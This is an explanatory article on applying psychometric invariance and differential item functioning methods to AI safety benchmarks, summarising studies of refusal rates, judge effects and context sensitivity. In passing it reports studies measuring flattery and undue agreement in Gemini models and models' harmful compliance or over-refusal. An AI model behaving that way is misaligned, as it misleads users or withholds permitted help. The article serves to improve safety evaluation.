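# Testing whether AI behavioral evaluations measure the same thing across contexts

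## What it means for an evaluation to measure the same thing in two contexts

A safety evaluation gives a language model a set of test prompts, scores each answer and reports a summary, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. People compare these results across languages, such as English and Swahili, or between last year's model and this year's. Every such comparison assumes that the prompts relate to the behavior being measured in the same way in both contexts. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, call this measurement invariance and have spent several decades developing ways to check it. In 2026, several research groups applied those methods to language models.

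Suppose a tester sends a model the same harmful request twice, first alone and then after a short user biography that mentions a job as a project coordinator, reading, films and occasional travel. The model complies the first time and refuses the second. The difference could be due to chance, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Even if the difference persisted over a hundred repetitions, it would have two possible explanations. The biography may have made the model more likely to refuse in general, or it may have changed how the model interpreted this one request without affecting its responses to others.

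Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, ran the comparison with that biography on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 multi-step malicious tasks for models that can use tools. Refusals rose from 47.7% to 56.8% for the open model DeepSeek 3.2, a net change of 16 tasks, and from 48.9% to 52.8% for OpenAI's GPT 5.2, a net change of seven. Refusals also rose on the benchmark's harmless counterpart tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 went from 27.8% to 38.1%, which suggests a general shift, at least in that model. This evidence is not conclusive, because a biography that led DeepSeek to refuse 16 particular tasks and had no effect on the other 160 would produce the same total as a slight rise in caution across all tasks. Distinguishing these cases requires the answers to individual tasks and some account of how a model's tendency and a task's features combine to produce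 an answer.

### Items, contexts and respondents

An *item* is one test prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer. The rule is included because a stricter one can make the same prompt a harder test. The *context* is everything around the item that may vary, including details about the user, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the language, the earlier conversation, and signs that the exchange is a test. A *respondent* is whatever answers the items, normally a model with its settings held fixed. For agents, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats the model and its scaffold as one respondent because the scaffold contributes a good deal to the result. The scaffold is the software that runs the model's tools and handles its errors.

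The scored answers form a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. A study of two contexts has two such tables. In safety testing, the "correct" answer is often a refusal, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out. When it is, an easy item is a request so blatant that nearly every model refuses it, and a difficult item is one that many models comply with, even some that refuse most other requests.

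The *trait*, written θ, is the tendency that the tester wants to measure, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The tester can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the answers to many items, assuming that what the answers have in common reflects the trait and the rest reflects the individual items and chance.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance of passing an item from the respondent's trait and a few numbers describing the item. The two-parameter logistic model, which Birnbaum published in 1968, is the workhorse:

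P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Its input is the logarithm of the odds of passing, measured in *logits*. Even odds are 0 logits. One, two and three logits correspond to a 73%, 88% and 95% chance of passing, and −1, −2 and −3 logits to 27%, 12% and 5%. A one-logit step therefore changes the pass rate by fewer percentage points as the rate nears 0% or 100%. In Yildirim's data, the biography raised Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate on harmful tasks by 2.9 percentage points, from 35.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 1.7 points, from 88.6%. Haiku's increase was nevertheless larger in logits, at 0.18 compared with 0.12 for Gemini.

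Thissen's *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* gives the standard reading of the two item parameters. The difficulty b is the trait level θ at which a respondent has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a is the amount by which the log odds of passing rise for each one-unit rise in θ. With a = 2, a respondent one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a respondent one unit below it passes 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the same respondents pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the item distinguishes them much less well. One would expect a low a for a refusal item whose outcome depends mostly on something other than the trait, such as whether the model understood the request. If every item has the same a, the items differ only in difficulty, and the result is the one-parameter or Rasch model.

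Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so the scale has no natural zero. Analysts choose one by convention, usually by setting the average trait of some reference group to 0. The lack of a natural zero matters when comparing contexts.

### Invariance, and two reasons for a lower score

An item is invariant across contexts if

P(response | θ, context) = P(response | θ)

An evaluation measures the same thing in two contexts if knowing the context does not help predict a respondent's answer once their trait level is known. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes this condition as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the observed scores, w is the latent trait or traits, and v is whatever divides the population into groups. He credits the definition to Mellenbergh (1989). F is the whole distribution of scores. For a pass-or-fail item,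 that is just the chance of passing. For a graded score, the condition can fail even if the averages match at each trait level, because scores may be more spread out in one context than in the other.

The definition allows averages to differ, because the trait may vary with v, as Meredith assumes it does. In a school test, v sorts each person into one group. A language model can answer in both contexts, so θ has to mean the model's tendency in a given context, and the same model may have a θ of 0.3 without a biography and 0.8 with one. Invariance is also relative to how the groups are divided. In Meredith's example, a test that is invariant between the sexes may not be invariant when each sex is split by age. Similarly, an item may function the same way with and without a biography in general, but differently for a nurse's biography than for a soldier's.

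*Differential item functioning* (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, meaning that respondents with the same trait level have different chances of passing it in different contexts. A *trait difference*, which psychometricians call impact, is a real difference in θ between the contexts or groups. Dorans and Holland (1992) start from this distinction in *DIF Detection and Description* and advise researchers to "compare the comparable". The advice applies directly to safety benchmarks. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) note in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that if one developer's models refuse more on average than another's, that is not by itself evidence of DIF.

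An average score cannot distinguish a change in the trait from a change in the items. A respondent with trait level θ = 0 passes an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0 half the time. If a test has two such items and a new context makes one of them 1 logit harder (b = 1), the pass rate on that item falls to 27% and the average falls by about 12 points, although the trait has not changed. The average would fall by the same amount if the trait dropped to −0.47 and both items kept their original difficulty.

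| What the context changes | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Item 2 becomes 1 logit harder | 50% | 27% | 38% |
| The trait falls by 0.47 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Item 1 becomes 1 logit easier, item 2 becomes 1 logit harder | 73% | 27% | 50% |

If the trait has fallen, as in the second row, we should expect the model to refuse less often on untested harmful requests. If only one item has changed, as in the third row, we should expect fewer refusals only on requests like that one. In the last row, the changes in the two items cancel out and leave the average the same, so an unchanged score does not prove invariance either. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning*, a guide for health researchers, warns of the same cancellation between questionnaire items.

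A shift of 1 logit is realistic for translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about a hundred smaller models the same questions in English and in other languages, and measured how far each item's difficulty moved after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. The average shift was 1.14 logits on a set of arithmetic word problems and 1.50 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which together come to roughly 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. However, these are tests of capability, and translation rewrites the item itself. A bland biography probably shifts difficulty less. DeepSeek's score rose from 47.7% to 56.8%, or about 0.4 logits for the benchmark as a whole, though single tasks may have moved further.

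However many answers are collected, they cannot distinguish a *common shift* of all the items from a change in the trait. If a biography makes every item 1 logit easier, each probability becomes σ(a(θ − (b − 1))), which equals σ(a((θ + 1) − b)), the probability after a one-unit rise in the trait. The data can show only that some items moved relative to others, so a finding of DIF depends on which items the analyst takes as fixed. Psychometricians call these anchor items. Thissen describes a study that compared clinicians' ratings of adolescents and adults on nine criteria for borderline personality disorder. The researchers used all nine criteria together as the standard of comparison, and all nine showed DIF. Adults tended to receive higher ratings on four of them, and adolescents on the other five. The natural interpretation was that the list measured two things, one that grows with age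 and one that declines.

The example also shows that DIF does not always come from faulty wording. Columbia Public Health distinguishes adverse DIF, which comes from an artifact such as a phrase that two groups understand differently, from benign DIF, in which the trait itself appears differently in the two groups. Suppose that a biography identifies the user as a nurse, and that a model becomes more willing to discuss lethal doses of a medicine but no more willing to help with burglary. A statistical test would flag the medicine item, but someone would have to read the answers to judge whether the model made a sensible allowance for the user's profession or complied because of an easy pretext. The extra compliance is real in either case, but it can't be generalized from that item to the model's overall tendency.

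### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

A context can change an item's difficulty (b) or its discrimination (a). If only b changes, the log odds of passing shift by the same amount at every trait level, and the DIF is *uniform*. If a changes, the size of the shift depends on the respondent's trait level, and the DIF is *non-uniform*. The table shows the effect of each change on an item with a = 1 and b = 0.

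| Trait level θ | Original item (a = 1, b = 0) | Uniform DIF (a = 1, b = 1) | Non-uniform DIF (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

Under uniform DIF, every respondent loses exactly 1 logit, which is a drop of 23 percentage points in the middle but only 7 at the bottom. Under non-uniform DIF, respondents at −2 gain 15 points, those at 2 lose 15, and those at 0 stay the same. If low and high respondents are equally common, the item's overall pass rate does not change. In a refusal test, this kind of non-uniform DIF would mean that the context makes the answer depend less on how inclined the model is to refuse, so permissive models refuse more often and cautious ones less often.

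In the bottom row, where θ = 2, both kinds of DIF lower the pass rate from 88% to 73%. A tester whose models are all cautious therefore could not tell which kind had occurred. Telling them apart requires models with a range of trait levels.

### Two literatures and one definition

The ideas come from two traditions that long had little to do with each other. Thissen traces the older one to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and to factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few underlying factors. Thurstone was concerned with whether the factors were real, and in 1935 he demanded that the weights connecting a test to them stay the same when the test moves into a different battery of tests. He wrote in 1947 that he did not expect the weights to stay the same across different populations. Comparing groups became central only later, when Jöreskog showed in 1971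 how to fit a factor model to several groups at once and Sörbom added the groups' average levels on the factors in 1974. Analysts could then estimate a difference in the trait separately from a difference in how the tests measured it.

Research on differential item functioning (DIF) began after critics asked whether unfair questions were to blame for the low scores of certain disadvantaged groups on published tests. In 1977 Frederic Lord compared the parameters of 85 items from the SAT, the American college admission test, between Black and White candidates and found that 38 differed significantly. He called such items biased. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) puts "item bias" in quotation marks beside the more neutral name "differential item functioning", which leaves the cause of the difference open.

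In his presidential address to the Psychometric Society, Meredith unified both traditions under the condition F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) and showed that it implies Lord's definition of an unbiased item. The two traditions still test differently. Factor analysts test whole blocks of parameters in sequence, which is where the terms configural, metric and scalar invariance come from, while DIF analysts test item by item because they want to know which questions to repair or drop.

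Researchers now apply both practices to safety benchmarks. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted one statistical model to harmful prompts in ten languages, and Stewart and colleagues tested single items for differences between developers. The letter v stands for language in the first study and developer in the second. Developer divides the AI models into fixed groups, as sex or race divides the candidates in a school test. Language is a context, and the same AI model answers in all ten languages.

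## Deciding which contexts and models to compare

A tester has to choose which groups to compare before collecting data. The groups can be kinds of model. Stewart and colleagues, for example, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and closed models with models whose weights are public. The groups can also be contexts, as in the language studies by Zhang and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues, with every model answering every item in every context, which is called a *crossed design*.

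### What a crossed design gains

Researchers who study school tests usually have to compare groups of different people, because they can't assign a test-taker's sex or first language. These groups differ in many ways at once, and so do models from different developers. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model may differ in size, training data, release date and refusal policy. Matching models on their overall tendency to refuse leaves most of these differences in place. Stewart and colleagues therefore treat a flagged item as evidence that the developers' models differ on it, but not as evidence of why they differ.

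A tester can send a model the same request with and without a given context, such as a biography. If nothing else changes, any difference in the responses beyond chance is due to that context. This experiment is hard to run on people because they remember the question. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a trial of AI coding tools by the research organization METR, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 software issues, some with AI and some without. A programmer who has fixed a bug already knows the solution, so the trial randomly assigned each programmer's issues to one condition or the other. No two programmers worked on the same issue, either. A tester can have a language model repeat a task as if for the first time by starting a new conversation, switching off any memory feature and, for agents, restoring the files and accounts that the last run changed.

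The gain is easy to see in the one-parameter model. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be a model's trait levels in two contexts, and b₁ and b₂ an item's difficulties in them. When the context changes, the log odds of passing change by

(θ₂ − θ₁) − (b₂ − b₁)

When a model answers the same items in two contexts, the change in its trait level is the same for every item. Suppose the log odds rise by 1.2 on one item and by 0.2 on another. Subtracting one from the other removes the change in the trait and shows that the first item has become 1 logit easier relative to the second. The analyst doesn't need to know how cautious the model was initially. In a comparison of developers, no model belongs to both groups, so the analyst has to estimate trait levels first in order to match the models, and any error in the matching carries over into the result.

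This calculation gives only relative shifts, because a shift common to all items looks the same in the data as a change in the trait. It also describes only one model, and the 1-logit shift could be a quirk of that model. To conclude that the item itself functions differently, the tester needs to see a similar relative shift across many models.

Contexts are easy to add, but each one adds comparisons and raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) works through the arithmetic for four models, which also applies to four contexts. Either way, there are six pairs to compare. If nothing differs and each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 26% when the tests are independent, and it was 19% in the paper's simulation. It is better to choose the few comparisons that matter in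 advance, starting with the contexts that the final claim will cover.

### When the right answer should change

Some contexts should change a model's answer. A clinician whose role the operator has verified may need a direct reply to a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, while a distressed teenager may need a very different one. Because an item includes its scoring rule, and the two cases need different rules, they are separate items with the same wording. A model that answers the clinician and redirects the teenager passes both. A tester who scored both answers by the rule "refuse" would record a failure with the clinician and might then report DIF, even though the error was in the scoring rule.

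The decision depends on the request and the contexts together, so the tester has to make it for each item and each pair of contexts.

| Request | Contexts | Should the right answer change? | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal dose of a painkiller | Verified clinician, distressed teenager | Yes | Two |
| Lethal dose of a painkiller | User who likes films, user who likes hiking | No | One |
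| How to break into a neighbor's house | Verified clinician, distressed teenager | No | One |

Only the second and third rows belong in a test of invariance. The first belongs in a separate test of whether the model responds properly to context.

The tester should write these judgments down before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the tester can too easily excuse an awkward difference as appropriate or call a sensible one a defect. Some cases will be disputed, such as a user who merely claims to be a clinician. Two people can label the items independently, and the tester can then set aside the items they disagree on or analyze them under each label.

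Even ordinary-looking questions can need testing in more than one context. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, but stayed at 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The pattern held for all three models in both domains. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against a large set of human ratings, and they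 warn that the size of the gap depends on the judge and its instructions.

The models in that experiment never saw the profiles, so the judge produced the whole difference. A tester who gives a new context to both the model and the judge can't tell whose behavior changed. Where the right answer should stay the same, the simplest precaution is to show the judge only the request and the answer. This doesn't always work, because an answer may reveal the context by mentioning the user's job, and some answers make no sense without the context. In that case, the tester can have the judge rate the same sample of answers with and without the context and see how much the ratings change.

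### Contexts that should change nothing

Adding a biography also makes the prompt longer and puts unrelated text next to the request. A control context shows how much of an effect comes from these changes. The control for a biography might be a passage of the same length about the history of a bridge. To test a single detail, such as the user's occupation, the control might be the same biography with a different occupation.

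*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used controls of this kind. The benchmark pairs 1,543 risky requests with documents averaging 5,424 words. For 400 of the requests, the study compared four settings: the request alone, and the request with random words, an irrelevant document or the original relevant document, with all three texts the same length. The four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 series, were least safe with the relevant document and about equally safe with random words and irrelevant text. In the Llama models, however, the three kinds of text differed little, and safety fell steadily as the text grew longer, so much of the effect in those models seems to come from length. A tester who had compared only the request alone with the relevant document would have attributed the whole effect to the subject matter. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison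 is just as useful for them.

The main results of *LongSafety* also show why the scoring rule must be the same in every context. All 16 models scored lower with documents than without. But *LongSafety* counted a model as safe with a document only if it answered safely twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 89.9% to 77.7%. If its two answers had been independent, the stricter rule alone would have lowered the score to about 81%. Two answers to the same request tend to agree, so the rule probably accounts for less of the drop than that, but the totals don't show how much less. The rule alone can't explain Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 74.2% to 13.4%, since independent answers would have left its score at about 55%.

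### Pronouns and an unrelated person

The most detailed study of contexts that should be irrelevant tests pronoun choice rather than safety. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 360 sentence templates with a missing pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The model had to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun. Each sentence makes clear who the pronoun refers to but gives no hint of that person's gender, so an unbiased model would choose each pronoun about half the time.

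Every template appeared in five settings. In the first, it stood alone. In two others, it followed a sentence about the same pair of people that used "she" or "he" for the other person, here the technician. In the last two, it followed an unrelated statement, either "The sky is blue" or "North is south". Kumar and colleagues collected at least 200 valid answers per setting from each model and listed the masculine option first in half the prompts. The models were GPT-OSS 20B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

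The pronoun for the other person changed all five models' answers, and the answers tended to repeat its gender. A feminine pronoun had the larger effect. The unrelated statements changed the answers less, except in Llama, where the average change was not clearly smaller.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the answers for 279 templates with published ratings of how feminine people consider each role. When the sentence stood alone, the ratings correlated with the choices of every model but Gemma. Researchers usually take such a correlation as evidence that a model has absorbed a social stereotype. When the preceding sentence contained another person's pronoun, the correlations weakened or disappeared, and only Llama's remained significant, in the masculine setting. For most models, the irrelevant pronoun became the best predictor of the answer.

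A simple habit, such as repeating the last gender mentioned, could explain much of this. To find out whether it explained everything, Kumar and colleagues used a method called Contextuality-by-Default. They took the sentences in 180 pairs, one about each person, and considered both orders. If a feminine pronoun counts as +1 and a masculine one as −1, and X and Y are the pronouns for the two people, the test is whether the following quantity is above zero:

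ΔC = |⟨XY⟩₁ − ⟨XY⟩₂| − |⟨X⟩₁ − ⟨X⟩₂| − |⟨Y⟩₁ − ⟨Y⟩₂|

The angle brackets denote averages, and the subscripts denote the two sentence orders. The first term measures how much swapping the sentences changes how often the pronouns match, and the other two measure how much it changes how often each pronoun is feminine. A model that always repeats the first gender produces matching pronouns in both orders, so the first term is 0 and ΔC cannot be positive. If a model instead uses each gender half the time, but always gives the pronouns the same gender in one order and different genders in the other, the first term is 2 and the others are 0. Shifts in the separate frequencies cannot account for that result.

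ΔC was positive for 19% of the pairs in Qwen, 22% in Llama, 27% in GPT-OSS, 39% in Gemma and 52% in Phi-4. Some of these positives may be due to chance, because a pair counted if ΔC was above zero by any amount with either ordering of the two options. For GPT-OSS, the share was over a quarter with the masculine option first and only 3% with the feminine option first. The formula in the appendix computes ⟨XY⟩ by multiplying the separate averages, which could never give a positive ΔC, so the reported results presumably use how often the pronouns actually occurred together.

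Some of the context dependence may also come from models mixing up the two people in the sentences. When Kumar and colleagues asked which person the blank referred to, accuracy ranged from 45% for Qwen to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma, and guessing would give 50%.

This is a good reason to check invariance in safety testing, but it doesn't indicate how many safety items would fail. Both pronouns are acceptable answers, so a model may be close to even odds, where a given shift in logits changes the percentages most. Borderline requests resemble the pronoun task more than blatant ones do. All five models were small. The study also did not estimate a trait, so it can't distinguish DIF from a general change in the model's tendency.

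The lost correlation is the more useful finding for safety testers. The femininity ratings were an outside check on what the answers reflected, and adding one sentence eliminated the correlation for most models. A tester could similarly check whether refusal scores still predict an outside measure, such as harmful compliance in real conversations, when the prompts include a biography or a long document. Kumar and colleagues suggest that testers may have to evaluate each context separately where the dependence on context is irreducible. The evidence so far comes from pronouns, but if the same held for many safety items, estimates from a few contexts would poorly predict results in the next one.

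### Repeated answers and independent models

Because a model's output is partly random, each cell of the response matrix needs several answers. If a model refuses a request half the time, its refusal rate over ten answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the difference between two contexts has a standard error of about 22. With 200 answers, as in the pronoun study, these fall to 3.5 and 5 points. Ten answers, the number Zhang and colleagues used, give little information about one item in one model and have to be combined across models or items. Running one context twice, as if it were two, also helps show how large a difference chance alone produces.

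Repeated answers make the estimate for a cell more precise, but they aren't new items or new models. The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 answers to 350 prompts, about 25 for each prompt. With ρ = 0.171, the design effect is 5.15, so the answers are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide as those the paper reports. The main effects kept the same direction after the correction.

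The same correction applies to models. The 61 configurations in the multilingual study are 16 base models, each run at up to four settings of temperature (which controls how random the output is) and a related sampling parameter. Settings of the same model differed in estimated trait by 0.044 on average, while different models with nearly the same overall failure rate differed by 0.465. The correlation within a model was 0.997, which gives a design effect of 3.8 and makes the 61 configurations equivalent to 16 independent respondents. Zhang and colleagues refitted their analysis to the 16 base models and got nearly the same ranking, so their main findings don't depend on using all 61 configurations.

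There may be fewer than 16 independent models, because six of the base models are versions of Gemini and four are versions of Grok, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard, agreement was higher for pairs from the same company and for pairs with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. Choosing models from different developers only partly reduces the overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

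Some agreement among models is harmless, because item response theory already accounts for items that are hard for everyone. Agreement is a problem when it remains after allowing for the trait and the item's difficulty. For example, if one company's training data include many refusals of questions about locks, all 11 of its models may refuse a lock-picking item unusually often. A test that treats the models as independent will count this as 11 separate pieces of evidence of DIF. In a crossed design, shared training doesn't invalidate the comparison of contexts within each model, but it limits how far the result extends to other companies' models.

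There is no agreed minimum number of models. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight from each developer, which they call a practical rule that nobody has validated. They chose simple tests partly because they doubted that 21 and 11 related models were enough to estimate items separately for each developer, though they note that the simple tests are also affected by this problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrected standard errors. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

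Dhar and colleagues included more than 100 models by using open ones with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The larger sample gives more stable item estimates, but the largest models may easily answer an item in Swahili that small models get wrong. A tester who cares about a few leading models may have to accept a small sample. They can report the number of base models and developers alongside the number of configurations, and repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time to see whether the result depends on one company's models.

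## Checking that there is one trait and one scoring rule

A DIF test compares models with the same trait level, and it doesn't check how their responses were scored. If the items measure several traits, two models with the same total may differ in every trait. If the judge is stricter in one context than in the other, the scores will differ even where the models behave alike. Either problem can make sound items look faulty, so a tester should check for both before testing any item for DIF.

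### How a mixture of traits produces DIF

Suppose a test has 50 requests for harmful help and 50 requests to recite copyrighted song lyrics. A model passes an item by not complying. One group of models passes 90% of the harmful requests and 50% of the lyrics requests. A second group passes 70% of each. Both groups pass 70% overall, so a tester who matches models on total score will treat the two groups as equal. Every harmful request will then look 1.35 logits easier for the first group, and every lyrics request 0.85 logits harder. All 100 items show DIF, although none is faulty. If the tester matches the models separately on each kind of request, the DIF disappears.

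The same thing can happen when one model answers in two contexts. A biography might make a model more cautious about harmful requests without affecting how well it remembers lyrics. If we assume there is only one trait, this can only appear as a shift of the harmful-request items relative to the lyrics items.

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several trait levels and lets an item depend on more than one:

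P(pass) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …)

In an *exploratory* model, every item may depend on every trait, and the data determine the discriminations. In a *confirmatory* model, the analyst assigns each item to a trait in advance, for example by assigning all lyrics requests to the second trait.

### Counting the traits

The quickest check uses the correlations between items. If the answers reflect a single trait, models that pass one item will tend to pass the others, and one pattern will account for most of the correlation. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation a pattern accounts for. Some eigenvalues are large by chance, so the analyst uses a method psychometricians call parallel analysis, which simulates random response matrices with the same numbers of models and items and the same pass rates. The number of real eigenvalues that exceed the simulated ones suggests how many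 traits there are.

The test can mislead in several ways. Pass-or-fail items of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than items of different difficulty, so one trait can look like two. The count is also unreliable when there are many more items than models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the test to 5,055 items and 134 models and found 22 components, which it treats only as an upper limit. Random variation in the answers can also make the first factor look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with exactly one trait and found that the first factor explained 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. A weak first factor may therefore mean only that the tester needs more answers per prompt.

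A confirmatory model estimates the correlation between the traits the analyst has named. If the correlation is close to 1, the two sets of items rank AI models in nearly the same way and one score is enough. If it is well below 1, an AI model's score on one set is a weaker predictor of its score on the other.

The most useful check is to hide some of the answers, fit models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and compare how well they predict the hidden ones. Extra traits nearly always improve the fit to the answers used for fitting, but they improve predictions of hidden answers only if they capture something real. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% for two possible outcomes scores 0.693. Raising e to the power of minus the log-loss converts it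 back into a typical probability.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues applied all three checks to HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines several safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets might measure a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyze. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. They removed two HarmBench items and analyzed 81 models' answers to the remaining 398. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks.

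HarmBench has three types of item. The 199 standard items are direct requests for something harmful, the 99 contextual items put the request inside a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items are requests for protected text. HarmBench also sorts its items into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

Several eigenvalues exceeded the simulated cutoff, but a single trait should have produced only one above it. Stewart and colleagues ran the prediction test five times, each time hiding a random fifth of the answers.

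| Model | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, one-parameter | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, exploratory | about 0.28 | 75% |
| Three traits, one for each item type | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter model adds a floor, a chance of passing that remains however low the trait is. It was the best of the one-trait models, but the three-trait model beat it in all five splits. The two-parameter result looks wrong, probably because the estimation failed. That model includes the one-parameter model as a special case, so it should fit the visible answers at least as well, but it fitted them much worse. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.322 and 0.258, as Stewart and colleagues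 also compare them.

The seven-trait model predicted slightly better than the three-trait model but required estimating 324 more quantities, so Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits. They don't claim that three is the true number. In the three-trait model, standard and contextual refusals correlated at 0.785. Copyright correlated at only 0.451 with standard items and 0.603 with contextual ones, probably because an AI model that never memorized a song's lyrics can't recite them, so it passes the item without refusing anything.

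*BenchMIRT* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's analysis of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, supports this reading. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, without using any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. HarmBench's standard and contextual items aligned with the safety dimension, but its copyright items aligned with it much less.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five splits. But the second trait lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual result from about 75% to 76%. A tester could reasonably combine the standard and contextual items for a rough comparison of AI models, but has much less reason to add the copyright items.

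### What happened to the DIF

Stewart and colleagues then tested the items for DIF between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had similar average scores (86.6% and 88.9%). In the main test, they sorted models into three bands of estimated refusal tendency and compared the two developers' models within each band. To set the cutoff, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the largest difference in each, so that a false alarm anywhere in a set of items would be unlikely. They also ran a logistic regression as a check.

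| How the models were matched | Items flagged by the main test | Items flagged by the logistic check |
|---|---|---|
| On the single score | 13 | 17 |
| Within each item type | 1 | 2 |
| Within each subject | 2 | 5 |

Most of the apparent DIF disappeared once the matching accounted for item types, as with the lyrics. Within subjects, the main test flagged only two items, both on cybercrime. Comparing closed and open models produced no flags under any matching, even though closed models averaged 77.6% and open models 50.7%.

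The fall from 13 to 1 overstates the change, because the cutoff was strict. With a separate 5% cutoff for each of the 398 items, the main test flagged 94 items under the single score and about half as many, 50, when the models were matched within item types. This is still more than the 20 or so false alarms expected by chance. Some of the remaining flags could arise because each developer's models are related to one another.

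Stewart and colleagues also warn that narrower matching can hide real differences. Suppose Anthropic trained its models to be especially strict about requests embedded in a story. Those models would pass every contextual item more easily, so their estimated level on the contextual trait would rise, and the items would show no DIF between models matched on that trait. The analysis would have counted a difference between developers as a difference in the trait. In the extreme case, where each trait has only one item, no item could show DIF.

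The right matching depends on which score people will use. If a leaderboard publishes a single refusal score, the 13 flags are a problem because models with the same score behave differently on the flagged items. If it publishes separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items, the better test is whether DIF remains after matching within each type. A tester can run both analyses and report the averages for each type alongside them, so that readers can see the differences between types that the narrower matching removes.

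### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked the same question about whole benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of eight safety benchmarks, which gave each AI model eight trait estimates, and then factor-analyzed the estimates for the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance between AI models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

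The first factor is called refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, had correlations with them between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so its average across all three could stay the same while its behavior changes a good deal. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third factor, contextual harm, correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

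It is less certain that there are three factors than that there is more than one. One version of parallel analysis retained three factors and another two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted the individual items directly and predicted the answers of models they had left out entirely. Adding a second trait improved prediction the most, adding a third improved it about half as much, and adding a fourth improved it little. They treat "at least two" as the safe conclusion.

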